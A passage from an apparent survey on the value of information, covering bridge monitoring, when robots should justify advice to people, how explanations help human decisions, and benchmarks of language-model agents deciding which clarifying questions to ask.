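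Other people may also respond to the information. Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM*, study a bridge whose owner pays for the monitoring system while a manager decides what to do with the results. The two may agree on the best action beforehand but draw different conclusions from the same data. The monitoring can then have negative value for the owner. A manager who insists on repairing above 10% would have the same effect on our owner as the regulation.

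*Multi-agent Value of Information for components' inspections* (Lin, Balcan and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to study systems in which each agent pays to repair its own component and all share the penalty if the system fails. Suppose a system works as long as either of two components works, and a failure costs each owner 30. Bob's component is broken, and he can repair it for 20. Ann's is broken with probability 70%, and she can't repair it. Bob repairs his, because he would otherwise expect to lose 21. A public inspection of Ann's component would change the probability that it is broken to either 60% or 80%, with equal chances. At 60%, Bob would expect to lose only 18 without repairing, so he doesn't repair, and Ann expects to lose 18 as well. The inspection is therefore worth −9 to Ann and 1 to Bob.

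The theorem also assumes that the agent has one probability for each state and maximises the average outcome. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers decision makers who accept a set of probability distributions and choose the plan with the best worst-case average. Learning the full state still never has negative value for them, but a partial signal can have negative value if they can't fall back on a plan that ignores it.

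Some figures are negative for a simpler reason. The 2019 paper also compares permanent sensors with optional inspections, and notes that the sensors can be the worse option if the inspections are more accurate. The theorem doesn't apply to that comparison because one source of information replaces another.

### One number, several diagnoses

Because an optimal and unconstrained agent with a correct model can't have a negative value of information, a negative value shows that at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. It doesn't show which one. The same sensor is worth −1.67 to the bridge owner in all of these cases:

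| Why the owner repairs after an alarm | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|
| A regulation requires it | Letting the owner choose |
| The owner's software repairs above 10% instead of 20% | Finding the best action again after the alarm |
| The owner thinks there are no false alarms | Correcting the false-alarm rate |
| The manager sees the alarm and insists | Showing the reading only to the owner |

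A developer who can rerun the model can test these changes one at a time. But if several assumptions fail together, correcting one may not be enough. An owner whose software has the wrong threshold would still repair too early even after the regulator dropped the rule.

The sensor's calculated value also depends on whose model is used. The owner who trusts every alarm thinks the sensor is perfect and therefore worth 4, so this owner will install it. Only someone who knows the true false-alarm rate would calculate −1.67. The regulated owner will refuse the sensor.

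Refusing information is weak evidence that the information is harmful. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes a model in which agents avoid information when their estimates of future reward are too optimistic, since learning more is likely to disappoint them. The paper cites an experiment in which people tended to avoid information about their attractiveness or intelligence after a hint that the news might be bad. Such an agent could refuse an inspection that would have improved its decisions, and an observer who saw only the refusal could not distinguish that agent from the regulated owner.

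### When a surprise reveal hurts

Mahmud and colleagues use an unanticipated reveal, in which the agent keeps its original policy. This can't hurt an agent whose policy is exactly optimal, even at beliefs it would never reach with its own sensors.

An approximate policy may work well only for the beliefs that usually arise. Suppose that maintenance software has learned to repair a part when its probability of damage is above 10%, although no law requires this and the best threshold is 20%. In ordinary use the probability is always 5%, so the software correctly does nothing and nobody notices the error. We then reveal whether the part has a surface crack. One part in three has a crack, and 15% of the cracked parts are damaged, but none of the others are. The software repairs every cracked part even though 15% is below the best threshold, so the value of the reveal is −1.67.

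The size of the error limits the harm. Suppose the policy's expected utility is never more than ε below the optimum at any belief. After one look, the agent expects at least the optimal utility minus ε, on average. The look can't lower the optimal utility, and the policy earned no more than that to begin with. So

value of one unanticipated look ≥ −ε.

For a reveal of K steps, the limit is −Kε, or closer to zero if later rewards count for less. In the crack example, the software makes its worst error just above the 10% threshold, where it pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. The limit for one look is therefore −10, well below the actual −1.67.

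A developer who sees a negative value for an unanticipated reveal should first check for sampling error, since the method estimates this value from simulated futures. If the value stays negative with more simulations, and the model and belief updates are correct, the policy is making a mistake at one of the beliefs that the reveal produces. This can expose a fault that ordinary driving would rarely trigger. A negative value for a guaranteed reveal is harder to interpret, because the method solves a new problem for the informed agent. The informed policy may be a worse approximation than the original, in which case the value isn't evidence of how the car would use the information.

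## Drones advising a treasure hunter: whether such explanations help people

Unlike an inspection or a reveal, which informs the agent that has to act, an explanation informs a person, whose attention is limited. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) use the value of information to decide when an explanation is worth interrupting someone for.

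In the game, a player walks through a maze and digs for buried treasure while drones with unreliable treasure detectors fly overhead. The drones share a map of the probability that each square hides treasure and update it with Bayes' rule after every reading. The software uses the map to plan a good route and draws it on the screen for the player, who can follow it or ignore it.

A new reading can change the route abruptly. Luebbers and Hayes (2024) recall in *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* that such changes often confused and frustrated players of an earlier augmented-reality game, and that many players wanted an explanation. The 2023 paper calls an explanation a "justification" if the system gives it when such a mismatch occurs, to convince the person.

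### When the drones explain themselves

The software compares the new recommendation with the plan it thinks the player has in mind. The first comparison is the reward mismatch:

D = |expected reward of the recommended plan − reward the player expects from their own plan|.

The second is the path mismatch, which covers the squares that only one of the two routes visits:

T = sum over those squares of g^(distance from the player).

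Here g is a number below 1, so differences close to the player count for more. Suppose g is 0.9 and each route has two squares of its own, one and two steps away. Then T = 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. If those squares were ten and eleven steps away, T would be 1.32.

The value of a justification J is the largest of three weighted scores, and the system gives the justification if this value exceeds its cost, C:

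V(J) = max(w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T)

V(J) − C(J) > 0.

The cost stands for the extra work of reading the justification and the risk that people start ignoring messages that come too often. The researchers tune the cost and the four weights for each task.

The software can't observe the player's plan, so it assumes that the player still intends to follow the last recommendation and expects the reward that went with it, even if the player has ignored the drones all game. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) propose a more flexible approach, in which the robot treats the user's trust and preferences as hidden parts of a POMDP and infers them before deciding when to explain.

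V(J) is the value of telling the person something. It is not the value of a fact to the agent, since the drones already have every fact in the message. It isn't a difference in expected utility either. Suppose that the player expects to find three treasures on the current route, and consider two ways the drones' map could change:

| New readings | Current route now worth | Best route now worth | Reward mismatch D | Gain from switching |
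|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current route looks even better | 5 | 5 (same route) | 2 | 0 |
| The current route looks bad | 1 | 3 (new route) | 0 | 2 |

The reward mismatch is large when the player has no reason to change course and zero when the player should change course. The path mismatch can still trigger a justification when a change is needed, but it would be just as large if the two routes were equally good.

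A true value of telling the player something would depend on how the player responds. If a justification raised the chance of taking the new route from 50% to 60%, and the new route was worth two more treasures, the justification would be worth 0.2 treasures, less the time spent reading it. The formula has no term for how persuasive a justification is.

### Ten students watch the game

To test the timing of justifications, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three 21-turn games to 10 graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The drones gave a justification every turn in one game, every fourth turn in another, and only when V(J) exceeded the cost in the third. The video paused at each of these moments, and the students rated how useful a justification would be, from 1 to 5.

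| Timing | Justifications | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| When value exceeds cost | 5 | 4.16 | 0.74 |

The formula evidently picked moments when the students wanted an explanation. Luebbers and Hayes later described its justifications as "significantly more useful", although the 2023 paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

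The low average rating for constant justification, 2.34, doesn't show that it makes the important explanations less useful. The average would have been the same if students had rated five of the 21 moments at 4.16 and the other 16 at 1.77. The students also watched rather than played, so their ratings can't show whether good timing leads to better decisions. A simpler rule, such as explaining whenever the route changes, might have done equally well.

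### Reasons about the map and reasons about the reward

The larger study kept the timing rule fixed and varied the content of the justifications. Two kinds described the environment. The global version alternated between the old and new probability maps of the whole maze, and the local version showed the probabilities only at the old and new digging sites. The other two kinds, which Luebbers and colleagues call "policy-based", described the results of following the old and new paths. The global version gave the number of treasures the player could expect to find overall on each path, and the local version gave the number of moves to the next treasure.

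The researchers recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 13 who found no treasure or were repeatedly inactive. That left 91 players in five groups of 17 to 19, including one that received no justifications. Everyone played two rounds of 60 turns in a maze of 18 by 27 squares with 25 treasures, and earned 5 cents per treasure on top of a $3 fee. The survey results cover 80 players because they also dropped careless or inconsistent answers.

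| Average | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns that triggered a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Interpretability of the justifications (1–7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

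Players given policy-based justifications followed the advice significantly more often and found significantly more treasure than either of the other groups. They also moved faster. But compared with players given environment-based justifications, they rated the drones as less trustworthy and less intelligent, and found the justifications harder to interpret. The groups did not differ significantly in how much mental work they reported.

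Someone who judged the justifications by the survey would therefore choose the kind that led to less treasure. Environment-based justifications did not significantly increase treasure, trust or perceived intelligence compared with silence.

The second row of the table leaves it unclear how policy-based justifications worked. On turns when a justification was due, players who received them followed the advice 7 points more often than players who received none, but the difference was not significant. Over the whole game, the difference was nearly 13 points. The justifications may have made players more willing to follow the drones in general, without doing much to settle their doubts about a particular change of route.

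Luebbers and colleagues recommend policy-based justifications where the robot's advice is better than the person's own judgment, and environment-based ones where the person is the better judge. The experiment supports only the first recommendation, because the drones gave good advice throughout. Following their advice had a correlation of 0.77 with finding treasure. The researchers warn that if the advice were poor, the same persuasive justifications would probably lead people to rely on it too much.

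Combining the two kinds of justification might work better than using either alone. In the earlier augmented-reality game, players who saw both recommended moves and a probability map performed best and gave the highest ratings for trust and interpretability. They could also depart from the advice without doing worse. The treasure study did not test a combined justification.

### A scout with a faulty camera

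An earlier experiment did include bad advice. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched buildings with a simulated robot scout. The robot used a POMDP to judge whether each building was safe, and the person decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

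The software filled in sentence templates from the POMDP. Some people heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard its confidence as a percentage, the readings of two sensors (a chemical detector and a camera), or the readings of those two and a microphone. The analysis covers 202 people, who each completed three missions with the same robot.

Explanations had no significant effect on people working with the reliable robot. With the faulty one, the results were:

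| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| "I understand its decisions" (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The value of information accounts for this pattern quite well. A person who knows that the camera misses gunmen learns little from a report that it saw none, and still doesn't know whether to put on the gear. Hostile voices on the microphone can change that decision, as can an unusually low confidence figure, which the robot produced when its sensors disagreed. Some of the benefit therefore came from new evidence about the building, which people could have used without understanding the robot any better.

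People's own reports are a poor guide to how well they understood the robot. Those given the confidence figure felt they understood it about as well as those given information from all three sensors, but a percentage can't show that the camera is at fault. Wang and colleagues found this concerning and acknowledge that they never tested what people knew. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment of the same design, in which people given better explanations again made better decisions when the robot was unreliable.

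### Comparing the robot's route with the user's

A person who is surprised by a route often has another one in mind. Kraske and colleagues' method lets the user draw that route, then explains how it differs from the robot's policy. They apply it to a robot with a limited battery that searches a grid for a missing person and gets extra points for visiting places of interest.

The explanation splits the value of each plan into features, much as Khan and colleagues did for fully observed problems:

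value = sum over features of (points for the feature × expected discounted number of visits).

The expectation covers every place the missing person could be. In the first example, finding the person earns 500 points and visiting a marked square earns 3.

| | Marked square | Missing person | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 366 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150 |

In the run the user asks about, the person is in a far corner. The user can now see this and asks why the robot didn't visit the marked square and then go straight to the corner. That path would have scored 334 in this run, against the robot's 270. The answer is in the table, which averages over all the places the person could have been, as far as the robot knew.

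The figures in the table are easy to misread as frequencies because they are discounted. The scores in this run imply a discount of 0.95 per move, since 500 × 0.95⁸ + 3 × 0.95⁴ = 334. The user's path crosses 9 of the 25 squares, so it finds the person 36% of the time, and discounting lowers this to 0.296. In Kraske and colleagues' sample explanation, the robot's policy finds the target "about twice as often". The true ratio is between 2.0 and 2.8, so this is roughly right here. But a policy that found the person just as often but later would also get a lower figure, and the same wording would then be wrong.

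The comparison also combines two advantages of the robot's policy. The robot covers more squares, and it can change direction when it detects something, while the user's path is fixed in advance. The battery allows a fixed loop through 23 squares, which would score 0.55 for finding the person. More than half of the gap between 0.296 and 0.731 is therefore due to the user's path covering so few squares, and at most 0.18 to the robot's use of its observations. A user who sees only the table can't tell how much each advantage contributes. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that real users would change their plans as they learned more.

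In the second example, the user asks why the robot skipped the most valuable marked square. Neither plan can reach that square before the battery runs low, so its figure is zero for both. The value of information would not explain the skip, because the robot isn't missing any fact.

Kraske and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. The closest evidence comes from a study of autonomous driving by Omeiza and colleagues, as reported in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026). People who received contrastive explanations of an autonomous vehicle understood it no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

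### The most an explanation could add

Before testing an explanation on people, we can ask how much it could possibly help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, answer this by treating the explanation as a signal in a decision problem. Let R(V) be the average score of a rational agent that sees the signal V and knows how V relates to the truth. They define three quantities:

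theoretical value = R(features of the case) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(features of the case) − R(the person's unaided decisions)

behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it.

The first is the most anyone could gain from telling the cases apart. The second is how much of that gain the person's own decisions leave unused. Only the third requires showing people the explanation.

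The first two formulas do not include the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction has no value to a rational agent that already has both, since the agent could have worked it out. Such explanations can help people only because people overlook things or lack the time to work out the explanations themselves.

The treasure hunter, by contrast, never sees the drones' sensor readings, so a probability map could help even an ideal player. A sentence calculated from that map could not help an ideal player if the map was already on the screen. Similarly, the question marks on the self-driving car's display would be redundant for an ideal developer who had the car's full model and current belief.

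The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people used an AI model to help judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's output raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The 95% confidence intervals for real and random highlighting overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so much of the improvement may not have come from what the highlights revealed about the model.

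In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's unaided decisions, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations.

### What a signal adds to what a person already uses

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, apply the same idea to a single signal, such as an AI model's prediction. Its complementary value is

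R(the person's decisions and the signal) − R(the person's decisions).

In their example, someone who gets caught in the rain without an umbrella loses 100, and someone who carries one on a dry day loses 50. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% and the person, after looking at the sky, makes the right choice 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. A rational agent with no information would always carry the umbrella and lose 30 on average. A rational agent that saw only the person's choices would lose 14 on average.

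| New signal | Value to someone with no information | Value beyond the person's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Another report of the same sky | 16 | 0 |
| A barometer, also 80% accurate, with independent errors | 16 | 1.6 |
| A perfect forecast | 30 | 14 |

The barometer loses most of its value when the person already has an equally good clue, as the free hint did in the tiger problem with three decisions left.

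A low complementary value shows that a person's decisions already contain a signal's information, but not that the person uses it well. Suppose a confused person carries the umbrella on every dry day and leaves it at home whenever it rains. A rational agent who saw these decisions could do the opposite and never lose anything, so every signal would have a complementary value of zero, even though this person needs help.

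The researchers tested the measure with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to use. One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four clear ones. The models were about equally accurate, but the first model's predictions had more than twice the complementary value.

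Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, according to SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. A third group saw this with highlights on the features that gave the prediction most of its complementary value. The table shows how many percentage points each combination took off people's average error:

| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
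|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Model with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The highlights significantly improved people's use of the first model. But the test treats each person's 12 estimates as independent, so it probably overstates how certain this result is. With the second model, which had less to add, people who saw the highlights improved less than those who didn't.

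Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information helped people more, but across all explanations the difference was small (6.24 against 5.96) and not significant. Without highlights, the other model did slightly better. Useful information in a prediction apparently helped people little unless something drew their attention to it.

Data from an earlier experiment, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, support the same conclusion. An AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

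### Whether people understand the agent better

The house-price experiment comes closest to showing people the value of information and measuring the effect. Estimates improved under some conditions, but participants did not have to explain how the model worked, and the model was not an agent acting over time. The drones used their version of the value of information only to decide when to send messages, so players never saw it. No user study has tested the question marks in the self-driving car, and the power-plant experiment tested explanations written by a human expert. It is therefore still unknown whether people understand a POMDP agent better when they see which hidden facts would be valuable to it.

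Ratings alone could not show whether the explanations helped people. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks, but they showed only a limited preference for it. People with the faulty scout had the opposite problem when a percentage made them feel that they understood the scout.

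A better test would ask people to predict what the agent will do. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked participants in a simulated rescue to read an explanation and predict the agent's next move. For the self-driving car, one group of developers would see the car's beliefs, and another would see the same beliefs with question marks added. Both groups would then predict what the car would do if it could observe a particular hidden fact.

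Some questions should involve a fact that is valuable only for a later decision, like the oncoming vehicle at the green light. Developers who took every question mark as a reason for the car's present action would get these questions wrong, and the display could leave them with a worse understanding of the car than showing only the beliefs would.

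## Language-model agents that ask questions: which missing facts would change the decision

Many AI agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text. Such an agent usually has no list of states, probabilities and rewards, only a person's request, which often leaves things out. For example, a dispatcher who asks for this morning's delivery routes may forget to mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. As in the tiger problem, the agent must choose whether to act now or find out more, but it needs another source for the numbers used to calculate what an answer is worth.

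### Pricing each missing fact with a solver

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) get the numbers from optimisation software. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or another language model, has notes on what is missing from the records or wrong in them today. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan, which it can revise twice if the operator rejects it.

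The operator answers only questions about specific objects. Otherwise, the agent could ask "any other constraints?" and get every note at once. This rule makes asking harder than in most offices, but it forces the agent to work out which facts might matter.

A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible under today's true conditions and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The regret of a missing fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

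regret = min over plans of [max of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)].

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km but fails if a driver has to be back by 10:00, and a 135 km route works either way. The short route could have a loss of 1, while the long one has a loss of at most 0.35, so the regret of the deadline is 0.35.

Regret uses no probabilities, so it differs from the value of information. If the deadline applies with probability p, the short route has an expected loss of p and the long one 0.35 × (1 − p). An agent that knows whether the deadline applies loses nothing, so the value of knowing is the smaller of these two losses. It is 0.05 when p is 5% and peaks at 0.26 when p is about 26%. The value can't exceed the regret, because a plan's average loss can't exceed its worst loss. A regret of zero means one plan is best either way, so the fact has no value at any probability.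 A large regret is harder to interpret, since the fact may be too unlikely to be worth asking about.

In the candy-blending task, as with the electricity price at the power plant, an outdated price can change the profit without changing the best decision. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were still correct, but the best blend would be the same, so using the outdated price causes no regret once the other facts are known. Using the outdated price of maltose does change the blend, and the regret is 0.093.

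Tang and colleagues pair many of the relevant facts with "twins", which sound just as important but have zero regret. In one task, two vehicles give door-to-door rides. The fact that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 changes the best plan. Its twin, that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, never changes it. An agent that reasons about its plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline more often than vehicle 2's.

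### What the models asked

The researchers first recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore built a simulated operator that behaves more like people, and used it to test four models:

| | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Difference | Loss of last plan |
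|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

When the models had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they got every fact at the start. Most of the failures therefore came from missing facts rather than an inability to solve the problem.

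The difference column also depends on how well a model plans, though, not only on how well it asks. DeepSeek has the smallest difference, although it learned fewer of the relevant facts than GPT-6.1 Sol (43% against 52%). It planned so badly on one group of large tasks that its loss was 0.59 even when it knew everything. When it had to ask, its loss on those tasks rose to the maximum of 1, an increase of only 0.41.

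The difference also doesn't distinguish an agent that never asked from one that heard the answer and left it out of its plan. The solver could separate these cases by finding the best plan given the records and the facts the agent learned. That plan's loss would come from failing to ask, and any further loss in the agent's own plan would come from failing to use the answers.

The three models that asked regularly showed only a weak preference for facts that mattered. Before their first plans, their questions covered 36% to 39% of the relevant facts and 27% to 31% of the twins. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

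Tang and colleagues judge an agent's question-asking by its first plan, because having a plan rejected also gives the agent information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two revisions.

### Agents that calculate the value of a question

Other researchers have the agent calculate the value of a question before asking it. In the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the task supplies the utilities and a language model supplies the rest. For a medical diagnosis, the calculation has four steps:

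1. The model gives a probability to each of 15 diseases.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how a patient with each disease would answer. This gives the overall probability of each answer.
3. It adds each possible answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities of the diseases again.
4. The software compares the expected utility of the best diagnosis before and after the answer.

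The average increase over the possible answers is the value of the question. The agent asks the highest-value question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. Otherwise, it stops asking and acts. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small.

Under this rule, the value of a question depends on the stakes. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points, while a correct guess in a game about animals earns 1. A question that raises the chance of being right by 2 percentage points is worth 0.2 points in the diagnosis and 0.02 in the game. If each question deducts 0.05 points, the agent should ask it only for the diagnosis.

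The third step is a weak point. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs always average to the old one, but nothing guarantees this when a language model estimates the probabilities afresh. Suppose the model gives two diseases equal probability, then raises the first to 70% after either answer to an irrelevant question. The calculated value is 7 − 5 = 2 points, although the answer is worth nothing.

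Dong and colleagues compared their agent with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident enough. The table gives the results for a mixture of the animal and diagnosis games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simpler rules had an advantage because they were tuned at each cost.

| Cost of a question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned rule |
|---|---|---|
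| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

(The scores appear to be totals over 11 games, because a rule of always asking five questions loses 2.75 points when the cost rises by 0.05.)

The agent did best at the three lower costs without any tuning, but at the highest cost it did worse than an agent that never asks. It probably overestimated the value of its questions, because an agent with accurate estimates can choose not to ask and so shouldn't do worse on average. Dong and colleagues also found the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. They report that the agent matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions across all their experiments.

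### When nobody can list what the user might want

Listing everything a user might mean is harder than listing 15 diseases, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write the list. For ambiguous factual questions, the paper's method, REVOIR, prompts the model for five possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, are the agent's belief about what the user means. The model then drafts five clarifying questions, predicts how a user with each intention would answer, and rates how well its final response would serve each intention. The agent asks a question only if the expected rating after asking, minus the costs, is higher than the value of responding now.

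(The paper uses "value of information" for the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the reward for acting immediately.)

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, direct answers scored 0.495 for correctness. Answers from a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.619, so there was limited room for improvement. REVOIR scored 0.544 with an average of 4.0 questions, and an agent that reasoned step by step without calculating any values scored 0.541 with 3.8, so the calculation made almost no difference. With two stronger models, REVOIR's answers were more correct than those of every step-by-step variant.

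A version that instead maximised information gain asked up to 9.1 questions but scored only 0.536. It kept reducing its uncertainty about the user's intention after doing so had stopped improving the answer.

In another version of the task, users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked about half as many questions, because answering had become another way to find out what the user meant. For a similar reason, a free hint in the tiger problem lost most of its value once the agent had time to listen.

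Unexpectedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than by any method that asked questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. A clarifying question can't improve a response that already serves every likely intention, just as a fact has zero regret when the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, which a user might dislike.

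Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on household tasks in which users have hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask about them, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points, probably because it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

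The users in these experiments were simulated. People who read a sample of the conversations about factual questions agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections.

The value a language model assigns to information also depends on the model. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 models the same pieces of information and measured how strongly each considered them worth pursuing. Most correlations between models were only 0.20 to 0.60. The wording of the instructions also changed one model's average score for information much like what it had already confirmed, which was 0.26 when the instructions said that repetition was less valuable and 0.89 when they didn't. The study concerns open-ended interviews, where no decision follows and there is no correct value for comparison,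 but it suggests that two agents with the same rule for asking could ask quite different questions.

### When the answer comes too late

An agent that has built half a report on a wrong assumption may gain little from learning the truth. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent usually needed with full instructions. Each figure below is the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" is what the user wants the agent to produce, and "input" is which data it should use.

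| | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Subtracting the last column gives the value of the information at each point. In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal was worth 0.38 after 10% of the work, 0.10 after 30% and nothing after 70%. In code repair, it was still worth 0.25 after 90%.

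Gulati and colleagues say in their summary that clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Their code-repair results contradict this, since late information about the goal or the input still helped a good deal. The clearest support for the claim is the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for inputs in the tool-use tasks, or about two of 28 cases.

The message was also an unanticipated reveal, like the one Mahmud and colleagues used for the self-driving car. An agent that knew it could ask later might start with the work that doesn't depend on the answer, which would make a late answer more valuable.

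In a second experiment, agents could ask questions at any time during 300 attempts at office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its attempts, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of these late-2025 models asks at the best time. But the evidence that goals need early clarification comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, supplying the goal partway through made no clear difference, whenever it was supplied (success was 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.12 without it), so asking late may not have hurt the agents there.

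### Why one question at a time can miss the point

Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's methods value a question as if the agent will act immediately after getting the answer. This shortcut fails for facts that matter only together, like two of the traffic signals in the self-driving car example. The 25-minute limit on each ride in Ask2Decide's ride-planning task is such a fact. The regret from not knowing it is zero for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141 for one that knows all the other notes. For the vehicle 1 deadline, the regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

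Tang and colleagues suggest an agent that uses regret to choose its questions. If the agent considered each fact's regret only in isolation, it would never ask about the ride limit. If it recalculated regret after every answer, it might eventually ask about the limit, but only if some other question seemed worth asking first.

In the tiger problem with one decision left, a single hint is worth 0 but two together are worth 5.72. If each hint reduced the score by 1 point, taking both would still gain 3.72, but an agent that values one hint at a time would refuse the first and so never get the second.

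In *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, Kamar and Horvitz (2013) studied an extreme case, Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers vote on the types of galaxies and software must decide when it has enough votes. Its statistical model identifies the type correctly 88% of the time with no votes and 98% with many. No single vote changes the model's first prediction, so software that considered only the value of the next vote would never collect any. But checking every sequence of votes is impractical, because each vote has six possible values and even ten votes allow 60 million sequences.

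Their method samples the sequences instead. Each simulation runs until no more votes are available, then draws a "true" galaxy type from the final belief. The software then works backward through the sequence, calculating the reward for stopping at each earlier point. After many simulations, it compares the average rewards for stopping and continuing at each point, and collects another vote if continuing is better.

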